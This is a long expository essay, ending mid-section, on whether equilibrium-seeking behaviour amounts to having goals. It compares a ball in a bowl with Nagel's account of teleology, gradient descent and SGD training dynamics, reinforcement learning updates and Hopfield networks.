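# Gradient descent as a rolling ball: training dynamics, settling networks and what a trained AI wants

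## Why a rolling ball is a problem for accounts of goals

A ball released anywhere on the inside of a bowl rolls down, rocks back and forth and comes to rest at the lowest point. Gravity, friction and the shape of the bowl explain all of this, and nobody supposes that the ball wants to be at the bottom. Engineers train most modern AI systems with a similar procedure, gradient descent, which changes a large set of adjustable numbers, step by step, in whichever direction most quickly reduces a measure of error. In some AI systems the signals inside the network also settle into a stable pattern, as the ball settles in the bowl. The ball reaches the same result from many starting points and despite interference, and people who argue that a trained system has goals of its own often point to the same behaviour in the system. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s over whether such behaviour is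 evidence of a goal, and the ball has been an awkward case for them throughout.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, discussed the rolling ball in *Intentions*, section 7.9 of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). He wrote that a ball on a slope seems to try to get round the obstacles in its path, and that a watcher who knew nothing of gravity might think it had the goal of moving down. Minsky first gives the usual answer, that the intention is only in the watcher's mind. He then compares the ball with Builder, a simple agent that stacks toy blocks. If someone takes Builder's blocks away, it takes them back, and if someone knocks the tower over, it builds the tower again. Builder overcomes harder obstacles than the ball, but it only finds blocks and puts them on other blocks. Minsky concludes that having a goal requires both persistence and some image or description of the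 wanted state. Neither the ball nor Builder has such an image or description.

Minsky calls a machine with both ingredients a difference-engine, but a paragraph later he blurs the line between these machines and others. He reports that the eighteenth-century physicist Jean Le Rond d'Alembert showed that one can predict a rolling ball perfectly by describing it as a difference-engine whose goal is to reduce its own energy. This requires friction, since a frictionless ball keeps its total energy and swings forever. The ball therefore has two accurate descriptions, one with a goal and one without, and no observation of the ball is evidence for one over the other. Minsky took this as a reason to stop asking whether machines "really" want things, and to talk of goals wherever that is simpler than talking of machinery. This is a sensible enough policy for describing machines, but it helps less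 when two people attribute different goals to the same machine, because they can then predict different behaviour in new circumstances.

### States, basins and energy

Several terms that describe the ball's motion also apply to neural networks. The *state* of a system is everything one needs to know about it at a given moment to work out how it will move next. For the ball, this is its position and velocity. An *equilibrium* is a state that stays the same if nothing disturbs it. A ball at rest in the bottom of a bowl is in equilibrium, and so is a ball balanced on top of an upturned bowl, although a slight push will make it roll off. An *attractor* is a state, or a repeating cycle of states, that the system moves towards from everywhere nearby. The bottom of the bowl is an attractor, unlike the top of the upturned bowl. The *basin* of an attractor is the set of starting points from which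 the system ends up there. A round bowl has one basin. An egg tray has a basin for each hollow, with ridges between them, and where a ball ends up depends on which side of a ridge it started. *Equifinality* means reaching the same end from different starting points or by different routes, which happens whenever an attractor's basin contains more than one starting point.

An *energy function* assigns each state of a system a number that the system's own motion never raises. For a ball of mass m, ignoring its spin, this number is the total energy E = ½mv² + mgh, where v is the ball's speed, h its height and g the strength of gravity. If drag on the ball is proportional to its speed, with some constant c, then E changes at the rate −cv², which is never positive. A ball that overshoots the bottom of a bowl climbs the far side, so its height alone is not an energy function. If the bowl is filled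 with syrup, the ball creeps down without overshooting, and height alone is an energy function. This explains equifinality without mentioning a goal. Wherever the ball starts, the number falls until it can fall no further, and in a smooth round bowl that happens only at the bottom.

Suppose the bowl's height grows with the square of the distance x from the centre. The slope is then proportional to x, and a ball in syrup moves at a speed proportional to the slope, so dx/dt = −kx and x shrinks by the same fraction every second. If k is about 0.69 per second, the distance halves each second. A ball that starts 8 cm from the centre is 4 cm away after one second, 2 cm after two and 1 cm after three.

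### The behavioural account of goals

The modern attempt to define goals by behaviour began with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on an unsuccessful anti-aircraft predictor, a device for forecasting where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell could reach it. The essay became one of the founding texts of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals.

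"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" describes an object only by what it does to its surroundings and how this depends on what the surroundings do to it, deliberately leaving out the object's inner structure. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as when somebody throws a stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. A torpedo homing in on a ship meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its movement has no final condition, even if the clockmaker had a clear purpose. Rosenblueth and colleagues kept the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that uses negative feedback, where the remaining error at each moment controls what the object does next.

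This scheme excludes the ball at the first division, because its roll is passive, with the energy supplied by whoever lifted it to the rim. That is a weak reason to exclude it, since the source of a movement's energy has no obvious bearing on whether the movement has an aim. Two of the three men, Rosenblueth and Wiener, do not seem to have held to it firmly. According to Tugby (2024), in *Teleology*, a survey of theories of purpose and function, they gave a magnetic compass as an example of a goal-directed thing in 1950. A compass needle swings, loses energy to friction and comes to rest pointing north, just as a ball in a bowl loses energy to friction and comes to rest at the bottom.

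The philosophers who took up the idea dropped the question of fuel and looked for goals in the pattern of behaviour. The main works are Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950), R. B. Braithwaite's *Scientific Explanation* (1953), and Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961) and 1977 lectures, *Teleology Revisited*. They wanted an account that would cover a hunting falcon, a heat-seeking missile and a kidney without appealing to minds, designers or future states that cause present ones. Nagel's version uses two marks of goal-directedness, plasticity and persistence, which *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) states as exact conditions.

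A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if and only if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. A system is *persistent* with respect to an outcome if and only if it compensates for any internal or external disturbance within a certain range, so that it stays on a path to the outcome. A disturbance is anything that would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate.

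Nagel also stated the idea more formally. He assigned a variable to each part of a system that matters for some state G. When the system is in G, a "primary variation" is a change in one variable that would take the system out of G if the others stayed the same. The system is "directively organised" towards G if, when a primary variation happens, the other variables shift so that the system stays in G or heads back towards it. The wider the range of variations it can compensate for, the more directively organised it is, so for Nagel this was a matter of degree from the start.

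Nagel's main example is the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* uses Nagel's simplified physiology, in which the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. After a long drink, the kidneys work faster and the muscles release less. After heavy sweating, the kidneys slow down and the muscles release more. The regulation is plastic because the blood can return to 90% from above or below, through different mixtures of the two adjustments. It is persistent because the adjustments match the disturbance in direction and size. Nagel added that if more water had entered the blood than actually did, the organs would have adjusted accordingly, so on his view goal-directedness covers disturbances that never occur as well as those that do.

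### The marble in the bowl

A marble in the syrup-filled bowl easily meets the first condition, plasticity, if the outcome is that the marble is at the bottom. A marble that starts 8 cm to the left of the centre and one that starts 6 cm to the right both end up at the same point, as does a marble that starts anywhere else below the rim. The definition would accept alternative paths instead of alternative starts, and the marble has those too, since it slides round a pebble on the slope and carries on down. Braithwaite read "starting positions" more strictly, to mean different surroundings, but this hardly helps to exclude the marble, which also reaches the bottom of a deeper bowl or an oval one.

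Persistence requires a disturbance and a compensating change. A finger could flick the marble out to 10 cm after it has crept in from 8 cm to 2 cm. The flick counts as a disturbance because the marble would stay at 10 cm if nothing else about the system changed. But the wall is steeper at 10 cm than at 2 cm, so the force towards the centre is five times as strong. The marble starts moving inwards at five times its speed at 2 cm, and reaches 5 cm after one second and 2.5 cm after two. The change in force has the right direction whichever way the finger flicked, and it grows in proportion to the displacement. It compensates only within a range, since a harder flick would send the marble over the rim, but the definition allows for a range. Kidneys, too, can compensate for only so much water. A marble in syrup gets closer to the centre without ever quite reaching it, but the account requires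 only that a system approach its goal or oscillate around it, as Bedau notes.

The system here is the marble together with the bowl, including its wall. The objection that the marble does nothing, and that gravity and the bowl do everything, therefore applies to only part of the system. Requiring the system to "make" its compensating changes in a stronger sense, as an agent makes a move, would bring back the notion of purposeful action that Nagel hoped to explain.

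Defining goals by what a system would do doesn't exclude the marble either, though the account needs this change for other reasons. A cat may crouch all night in front of an empty mousehole. It plainly has a goal, but we can't infer that goal from its successes, because it has none. Tugby describes the obvious remedy, which is to say that the cat would have gone after a mouse if one had appeared. The marble passes this test as easily as the old one. Left alone at the bottom of its bowl, it never shows any persistence, but it would still come back if somebody pushed it.

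Nagel himself discussed a ball in a bowl, along with a pendulum set swinging by a gust of wind, and declined to call either goal-directed. His reason, as Bedau quotes it, was that the label would then fit "well nigh all processes" and so be superfluous. A cup of hot tea, for example, cools to room temperature whatever temperature it starts at, and does so again after a top-up. If that gives the tea a goal, then saying that a falcon has a goal tells us almost nothing about the falcon. Bedau adds that the two definitions mishandle breakdowns. If damaged kidneys hold the blood steadily at the wrong concentration, the definitions make that concentration the goal, and nobody could say that the kidneys are failing at anything.

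These are good reasons for wanting a narrower concept, but they do not show that the marble differs from the kidneys in any way that matters. Nagel acknowledged this in 1961. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures, Teleology Revisited*, quotes him on the physics before Newton, when people regarded even falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed because each was moving to its natural place. Better physics led people to stop classifying them that way. Nagel left open whether the distinction between goal-directed and other processes always has an objective basis. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, makes the related complaint that Nagel and his contemporaries assumed they already knew which cases were goal-directed and tested their definitions against those cases. Nagel did this with the marble when he borrowed a further requirement from Sommerhoff,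 the orthogonality condition, to exclude cases like it. The condition is, roughly, that the variables which compensate for each other could be set independently.

Another option, raised in *Teleology*, is to accept that directive organisation comes in degrees and that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed, only much less so than a homing missile. This view needs a way to measure the degree, and Lee and McShea (2020) supply one in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*. They measure persistence as the tendency to return to a trajectory after a perturbation, and plasticity as the tendency to find a trajectory to the goal from a variety of starting distances. They tried the measures on bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and on a person following a gradient of heat. But they offer the measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, so a high score does not by itself show that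 a new system is goal-directed. The ball might not even score low. Within its bowl, it returns after every push and reaches the bottom from every distance. It can't do this outside the bowl, but a bacterium can't find its goal without a gradient to follow either.

### From goals to desires

The most familiar theory of desire does not clearly rule out a rolling marble having desires. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a widely endorsed picture, which it traces to David Hume, that characterises desire by its role. Beliefs represent how things are and how one could change them, desires draw the agent towards some change, and together they produce action. The motivational theory of desire turns this into a definition. In the simple version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, an organism desires p if it is disposed to act so as to bring about p. This is too broad,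 because it implies that a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter. Many philosophers therefore prefer a version that includes belief, on which to desire p is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring p about.

The improvement is real, and it is also where the marble gets back in. A stutter is a single fixed pattern, whereas a woman who wants to get to the station takes the bus, walks if the bus fails to come, and calls a taxi if it starts to rain. What persuades an onlooker that she wants to be there is that her means vary and the end stays put. Those are plasticity and persistence again, and if they are the mark of desire, then the marble desires the bottom of the bowl. The natural reply is that a marble has no beliefs. So it hasn't, but the reply only works if there is some way to tell which things have beliefs without first deciding that their behaviour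 has a goal. Someone determined to save the marble could call the slope under it its "belief" about which way is down, and remark that it always takes the course which that belief recommends. This is silly, and the wording of the theory does not explain why. (Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, to reward or to judgements about what is good, and each would treat the marble in its own way.)

### What moves in an AI system

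An AI system raises a difficulty that the marble does not, because several things in it might play the part of the ball. A neural network is a large mathematical function built from many simple units, each of which takes in numbers from other units and passes a number on. The *weights* are the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, and a large model has billions of them. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed once the system is in use. The *activations* are the numbers the units produce as the network processes a particular input. They change with every new input, even when the weights do not.

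The *loss* is a number, computed during training, that measures how badly the network did. For a language model, it is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next in a text. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that maps what the trained system observes to what it does. A chess program's policy maps positions to moves, and a robot's maps camera images to motor commands.

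During training, the weights move and the loss falls. If an engineer scrambles some of the weights and resumes training, the loss will usually fall again, much as the marble comes back after a flick. In some networks, the activations also settle. With the weights fixed, they drift towards an attractor, and a partly garbled input can end in the same stable pattern as a clean one. When the trained system is in use, its policy acts on something outside the network. A delivery robot that finds a corridor blocked may turn round and reach the same door by another route.

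Training can look like the pursuit of a low loss, a network's settling like the pursuit of a stable pattern of activations, and a policy's behaviour like the pursuit of a parcel at a door. Someone who says that an AI wants a low loss, because training drove the loss down, is talking about the weights. Someone who says that it wants the parcel delivered, because it went round the blockage, is talking about the policy, which may never register the loss. So a claim that an AI wants X needs to specify which process it is about. Anyone who makes the claim must also answer the question Nagel faced about the marble, which is what would show that the process has a goal, besides its reaching one end by many routes.

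## How gradient descent resembles a rolling ball, and where the likeness fails

In one idealised case, training and a marble in syrup obey the same equation. Let x be the position of a ball, m its mass, V(x) its potential energy and c the strength of the friction. Newton's second law gives

m d²x/dt² = −c dx/dt − ∇V(x)

Here ∇V is the *gradient* of V, the list of its slopes in every direction the ball can move. The minus sign means the force points downhill. If the ball is light and the syrup is thick, the left-hand side is tiny compared with the friction. Setting the left-hand side to zero gives c dx/dt = −∇V(x), the equation for the marble in syrup.

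If we replace the ball's position x with the list θ of all the network's weights, replace the potential energy with the loss L, and choose the unit of time so that c is 1, the ball's equation becomes dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), which mathematicians call *gradient flow*. Davenport (2021) makes the same connection in the lecture notes *Accelerated first-order methods*, where the equation for a particle with friction becomes gradient flow when the mass is zero.

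The chain rule of calculus then gives the rate at which the loss changes:

dL/dt = ∇L · dθ/dt = −‖∇L‖²

Under gradient flow, the loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², the sum of the squares of all the slopes. This sum is never negative, so the loss never rises, and it stops falling only where every slope is zero. The loss is therefore an energy function for gradient flow, just as height is for a marble creeping through syrup.

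This does not prove that the weights come to rest at the bottom, because the slopes are also all zero at a saddle, the equivalent of a mountain pass. Some losses also have no bottom. If L = e^(−θ), the loss approaches zero as θ grows, so gradient flow keeps increasing θ for ever, more and more slowly.

The usual picture of the loss as height in a landscape is also slightly inaccurate. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Heavy sphere, method of the* gives an equation for a point moving over an actual surface, in which the pull is the slope divided by one plus the slope squared. On a 45-degree slope, this divisor halves the pull. Near the bottom of a valley, the divisor is close to one, so the entry omits it.

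### Steps in place of a smooth flow

A computer can't follow the flow continuously, so gradient descent moves the weights in jumps:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ)

The number η is the *step size*, or learning rate, and an engineer chooses it. Suppose a network has a single weight and the loss is L = ½λθ², a bowl with its minimum at zero. The constant λ is the *curvature*, the rate at which the slope changes. With λ = 10, the slope at θ is 10θ, so each step multiplies θ by 1 − 10η. Starting from θ = 1, three step sizes give very different results:

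| Step size | Multiplier | Next three values of θ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | halves at each step |
| 0.19 | −0.9 | −0.9, 0.81, −0.729 | overshoots but converges |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | −1.1, 1.21, −1.331 | diverges |

The weight converges only if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which requires a step size below 2/λ, or 0.2 here. A real ball has no such limit because gravity acts on it continuously. The force reverses as soon as the ball crosses the bottom, and a steeper bowl only brings it back sooner. Gradient descent uses the slope at the start of each step for the whole step. With a step size of 0.21, a weight of exactly zero would stay there, so the minimum is still an equilibrium, but any displacement from it grows. Whether nearby weights converge to the minimum therefore depends on the step size the engineer chooses as well as on the shape of the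 loss.

The comparison with a ball becomes more literal in the *heavy ball* method, or momentum, which goes back to Polyak (1964), in *Some methods of speeding up the convergence of iteration methods*. The rule adds a fraction β of the previous step to the new one:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ) + β(θₖ − θₖ₋₁)

Qian (1999), in *On the Momentum Term in Gradient Descent Learning Algorithms*, showed that with momentum, the weights behave like damped springs near a minimum. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, worked out the corresponding mass, η(1 + β)/2, and friction, 1 − β. For a typical β of 0.9, the effect of a push takes about ten steps to die away. Without momentum it takes about half a step, which is why plain gradient descent resembles the marble in syrup. The potential energy in their equation is the loss plus any penalty on large weights.

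With momentum, the weights can overshoot, so the loss alone is no longer an energy function. Only the sum of the loss and the kinetic energy is certain to fall. But momentum allows larger steps. *Why Momentum Really Works*, an interactive article, derives the new step size limit of (2 + 2β)/λ. For β = 0.9 and λ = 10, the limit is 0.38, so the step size of 0.21 that diverged in the table would now converge.

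### Training at the edge of stability

In a network with many weights, the curvature of the loss differs from one direction to another. Researchers call the largest curvature the *sharpness*, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A step size that is too large for just one sharp direction can make the whole run diverge. If a bowl has curvature 20 in one direction and 1 in another, gradient descent converges in both with a step size of 0.09, but diverges in the sharp direction with a step size of 0.11.

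The classical theory therefore suggests that the sharpness must stay below 2/η throughout a successful run. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that training can succeed with the sharpness at or just above this threshold. They trained networks with plain gradient descent, using every training example at each step. One small network learned to classify 5,000 photographs with a step size of 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. The sharpness rose until it reached 200. The weights then began to bounce back and forth along the sharpest direction, further each time, and after about 215 steps the loss jumped. In a simple bowl, the run would have begun to diverge at this point. Here the loss went back to falling, with many short rises on the way, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200.

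The same thing happened across a range of networks and tasks. When the experimenters cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 mid-run, the sharpness immediately started climbing and levelled off at the new threshold. Smaller steps can avoid the bouncing, but training then takes more steps. In one comparison, a stable run took 3,700 steps and a run with larger steps took 1,000. For a standard image network, the sharpness under near-continuous training peaked at 2,227.6, so a stable run would need a step size below about 0.0009, which Cohen and colleagues (2021) consider "completely unreasonable".

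*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) explains why these runs don't diverge. Suppose the weights are bouncing a distance x to either side of the middle of a valley. The slopes on the two sides point in opposite directions and mostly cancel. This leaves the slope along the valley plus ½x² times the gradient of the sharpness. The bouncing therefore pushes the weights towards places where the valley is wider. Once the valley is wide enough, the bouncing dies down, and the weights drift back towards sharper regions until the bouncing starts again.

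Two weights are enough to show one such cycle. Suppose a network's output is the product ab, the correct output is 1, and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². The loss is zero along a whole curve, where the sharpness is a² + b². The sharpness is therefore 2 at the point (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, 0.5). With a step size of 0.6, the threshold is about 3.33. If training starts at a = 2 and b = 0.51, the loss is only 0.0002, and gradient flow would barely move the weights. But the curvature there is too high for gradient descent's steps, and after nine of them the loss has risen to 0.31. Within twenty steps, the weights have settled near a = 1.42 and b = 0.70, where the loss is practically zero and the sharpness is about 2.5.

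This example lacks the steady rise in sharpness seen in deep networks, and that rise still has no theoretical explanation. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) analyses another simple function, on which gradient descent does converge, at a point where the sharpness is just under 2/η. The theory is still developing, and *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) studies the subject using the mathematics of sudden changes in a system's behaviour.

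The regulation of sharpness poses a difficulty for accounts that define goals by behaviour. Sharpness reaches 2/η in many different networks and returns there after a disturbance, so it shows both plasticity and persistence. It does so through negative feedback, which Rosenblueth and colleagues treated as the defining feature of teleological behaviour. Yet nobody chose this value as an aim, and it does not appear in the loss. If reaching an end by many routes were enough for a goal, training would have the goal of reaching a particular sharpness as well as a low loss.

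A weaker form of the energy argument still holds. A *central flow* is a smooth path that averages out the bouncing, and the loss along it never rises, although it falls no faster than under gradient flow. The actual weights bounce between the valley walls, so their loss is higher than on the averaged path, which runs close to the valley floor. In tests on several kinds of network, the central flow stayed close to the actual weights over long stretches of training, while gradient flow drifted away from them. The derivation is informal, though, and the central flow's predictions get worse with very large steps and after large spikes in the loss. The derivation also covers only training that uses all the data at every step, which is rare in practice.

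### When the loss levels off and the weights keep moving

Most training uses *stochastic* gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slopes at each step from a small random batch of examples. *The Loss Landscape*, a short essay on the metaphor, points out that we can describe this either as a landscape that changes with every batch or as a fixed landscape whose slopes are uncertain. In the second description, which is easier to work with, the ball rolls through the fixed landscape while errors in the estimated slopes keep jostling it.

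Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, tested whether such a ball comes to rest. They trained ResNet101, an image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and Transformer-XL, a language model, on text from Wikipedia. In both cases the loss levelled off, but the gradient over the whole training set did not shrink to zero. One ImageNet run continued for 300 passes through the data but made no clear progress after about 50.

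This contradicts gradient flow, under which a level loss means a zero gradient. In the ImageNet run with a step size of 0.1, the gradient's size stayed above roughly 0.4. Under gradient flow, the loss would then fall by about 0.1 × 0.4² = 0.016 at each step, and a loss of 2.5 would reach zero in under 160 steps. A single pass through ImageNet takes thousands of steps, so the steps must have been cancelling one another out.

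Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a function of two weights, 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂, and no randomness. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent converges. With 0.04, it ends up jumping among a few points forever, and only the average loss over time settles. They propose that in large networks, too, the weights keep moving while their distribution, meaning how often they visit each region, settles. However, the gradient did go to zero in their experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs that networks can learn almost perfectly.

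Kunin and colleagues found similar wandering in fully trained networks. They trained five standard image classifiers for ten more passes through the data. The weights moved at a nearly constant speed and kept getting farther from their starting point, although performance had stopped improving.

In *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) argue that the wandering follows loops. They define a new potential that is low where the weights spend much of their time in the long run. This potential equals the loss only if the random error in the slopes is equally strong in every direction. In the networks they measured, the error was confined to between 0.3% and 2% of the directions. By their analysis, the weights' most likely positions are therefore not the minima of the loss, and the uneven error adds a steady circulating motion.

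The evidence that the weights move in loops is weaker than the evidence that they keep moving. Chaudhari and Soatto trained a very small network for 100,000 passes on images of handwritten digits, shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. They found slow periodic components in the movement of the weights, but no sharp peaks at particular frequencies. Their proof assumes that the weights have a single long-run distribution and that the circulating part of the motion has a special form. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (2024) proves under different assumptions that the weights end up concentrated around certain stable sets of minima, which is closer to a jostled ball in a bowl. It is unclear which result better describes a large network. Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo write in *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) that almost nothing is known about the relevant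 equations when the loss is not bowl-shaped.

A network's weights can keep changing while its behaviour stays much the same, because different weights can produce similar outputs. Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022), in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, therefore look for stability in the function that the network computes. They report that some statistics of that function can settle to the same distribution from any starting point, even when the weights do not.

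### Long valleys and short runs

In the two-weight example, the points of zero loss formed a continuous curve. Deep networks seem to have something similar on a much larger scale, unlike an egg tray, whose hollows are separate. Experiments from the late 2010s onwards found winding paths of low loss between networks that researchers had trained separately. *The Loss Landscape* offers the intuition that a wall can't easily block every direction when there are a billion of them.

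This changes what happens after a disturbance. If someone moves the two weights from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5), the loss is zero before and after, so gradient flow does nothing to bring them back. If someone moves them off the curve, gradient flow returns them to it, but generally at a different point. Training restores the low loss and not the particular weights, whereas the marble always returns to the same place. (Two networks with equal loss on the training data may still behave differently elsewhere.)

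Many runs also end before the weights can reach a minimum. Some of the runs in Cohen and colleagues' 2021 paper stopped when the network classified 99% of its training examples correctly, and developers of large language models commonly fix the amount of training in advance. In the simple bowl, stopping early can leave a large error in directions with little curvature. Suppose the curvatures in three directions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and the step size is 1. The error in the first direction disappears in one step. After 100 steps, the error in the second is less than a ten-thousandth of its original size, but the error in the third is still 37% of its original size.

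Engineers sometimes stop training early on purpose. *Why Momentum Really Works* explains that the slowest directions are also the most affected by noise in the data, so a network that has not reached the minimum often does better on new examples. Engineers also commonly shrink the step size towards the end of a run. This reduces the bouncing and lets the weights sink towards the valley floor, but small enough steps would halt the weights on any slope.

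### Training without a fixed landscape

In the cases so far, there was at least one surface to roll down. Some methods of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, have no such surface. A standard example is *temporal-difference learning*, which trains a network to predict how much reward will follow from a given situation. Call the prediction V(s) for a situation s. After one move, the system has received a reward r and is in a new situation s′. The method computes the error

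δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It then adjusts the weights to bring V(s) closer to r + γV(s′). But V(s′) comes from the same network, so the adjustment also moves the target.

If an update rule follows the slope of some surface, the second weight must affect the first weight's update exactly as much as the first weight affects the second's, because the order of second derivatives does not matter. Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, explain that the average temporal-difference update can fail this test, and so not be the gradient of any function, even in the linear case, where V is a weighted sum of features of the situation.

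The weights may still settle even when their updates don't descend a loss. For example, a point that moves according to dx/dt = −x + y and dy/dt = −x − y fails the test, because y pushes x up while x pushes y down, so its motion isn't a descent on any surface. Yet the point spirals in to (0, 0), and its distance from there shrinks steadily, which makes that distance an energy function. Liu and Olshevsky show that linear temporal-difference learning is similar, in that its average update always points partly towards the final answer. *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies* (2018) proves that the method really is gradient descent in the special case of reversible policies, under which the system makes each move as often as the opposite move in the long run. For networks in general there is no such guarantee, and the method can diverge.

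*Policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a policy directly to earn more reward, have a related problem. The usual justification for them is that they follow the gradient of the expected reward, with later rewards discounted by γ. Nota and Thomas (2019) point out in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that most implementations leave out one of the discount factors in the formula. They prove that for every γ below 1 there are tasks on which the update is not the gradient of any function, a result they kept in a corrected version of October 2026. They also construct a task on which the update leads to the worst possible policy, by both discounted and undiscounted reward. That task uses the extreme value γ = 0, and in many other tasks the omission does little harm. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the common update as a biased approximation to the gradient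 of the undiscounted reward.

In *self-play*, a system trains against a copy of itself, and each side's improvement changes the other side's problem. In the simplest version, one player adjusts x to increase the product xy, while the other adjusts y to decrease it. If both follow their own slopes continuously, then dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x, and the pair (x, y) circles the equilibrium at (0, 0) forever. With separate steps of size 0.1, the circle widens by about 0.5% per step, so after 100 steps the players are 64% further from the equilibrium than when they started. Each player is doing gradient descent or ascent correctly, but on a surface that the other player keeps tilting. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies of games that fail to converge in this way. Practical systems often use averaging or a pool of past opponents to reduce the cycling.

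### How much of the comparison survives

Gradient flow is literally equilibrium-seeking on a loss with a single bowl, and so is gradient descent if the steps are small enough. This remains true with momentum, though the energy function is different. For full-batch training of deep networks at practical step sizes, the evidence supports only the claim that the loss falls on average. With random batches, the loss tends to level off, and the distribution of the weights may settle even as the weights themselves keep moving. In temporal-difference learning and self-play, the weights may converge, circle or diverge, depending on the task and the method. It is therefore much safer to say that training tends to lower the loss than that it comes to rest at a minimum, and even the safer claim applies only if the loss function is fixed.

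The optimiser, the program that updates the weights, does resemble the ball in the information it uses. At each step, plain gradient descent uses the current weights, the slopes from the current batch and the step size. Momentum adds a running total of earlier slopes. *Why Momentum Really Works* shows that, with momentum, the weights at any point in training equal the starting weights minus a weighted sum of all the slopes so far. Adam, a widely used optimiser, also keeps a running average of the squared slopes. None of these rules uses the location of a minimum, the loss at any distant setting of the weights, or the sharpness, even though the bouncing regulates the sharpness.

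The rules don't use the value of the loss. If an engineer added 1,000 to the loss everywhere, the slopes would be the same, and so would every step of training. Minsky required a machine with a goal to have some image or description of the wanted state, and these optimisers have none. Some methods come a little closer, such as a *line search*, which Davenport mentions as a way to choose the step size. It tries several steps and compares the resulting losses. Much of the persistence of a real training run comes from the engineers, who do have a description of what they want. They watch the loss, cut the step size when progress stalls, and go back to an earlier copy of the weights if a run goes wrong.

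## How Hopfield and energy-based networks settle

In some networks, the activations settle while the weights stay fixed. The physicist John Hopfield described the best known of these in 1982, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for this work.

In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), Hopfield wanted a memory that could retrieve a whole item from part of it. His example is a reference to a 1941 physics paper by Kramers and Wannier, which such a memory should find from "& Wannier, (1941)", and ideally from a misspelling of it. He pointed out that any physical system with many stable states can serve as such a memory. Each stable state represents an item, a fragment of the item starts the system near that state, and the system's motion toward the state fills in the rest. He illustrated this with a particle moving with friction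 in a well with two minima, which is roughly a ball rolling to rest in one of two hollows.

### Two-state units and their energy

A Hopfield network has N units, and each unit i has a state sᵢ of +1 or −1. (Hopfield mostly used 1 and 0, but the argument is the same.) Every pair of units i and j has a weight wᵢⱼ. The weights are symmetric (wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ), so the two units affect each other equally strongly. No unit is connected to itself.

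The units update one at a time, in random order. When unit i's turn comes, its input is the sum of the other units' states, each multiplied by the weight between them:

hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ

The unit's state becomes +1 if this input is positive and −1 if it is negative. If the input is zero, the state stays as it was. The energy of the whole network is

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, summed over all i ≠ j

The factor of ½ corrects for the sum counting each pair twice. A pair of units with a positive weight lowers the energy when their states are equal, and a pair with a negative weight lowers it when their states are opposite.

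It takes only a few lines to prove that no update raises this energy. Suppose unit i changes from sᵢ to sᵢ′ while the other units stay the same. Only the terms containing sᵢ change, and because the weights are symmetric, those terms add up to −sᵢhᵢ. The change in energy is therefore

ΔE = −(sᵢ′ − sᵢ)hᵢ

A unit switches to +1 only if hᵢ is positive, and then sᵢ′ − sᵢ is 2. It switches to −1 only if hᵢ is negative, and then sᵢ′ − sᵢ is −2. Either way, the energy falls by 2|hᵢ|. The network has a finite number of states, so the energy can't keep falling forever, and the network must eventually reach a state in which no unit changes.

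### Four units and one pattern

Hopfield stored a pattern ξ by setting the weights with a *Hebbian* rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. For a single pattern, the rule is wᵢⱼ = ξᵢξⱼ, so two units with the same state in the pattern get a weight of +1, and two units with opposite states get −1.

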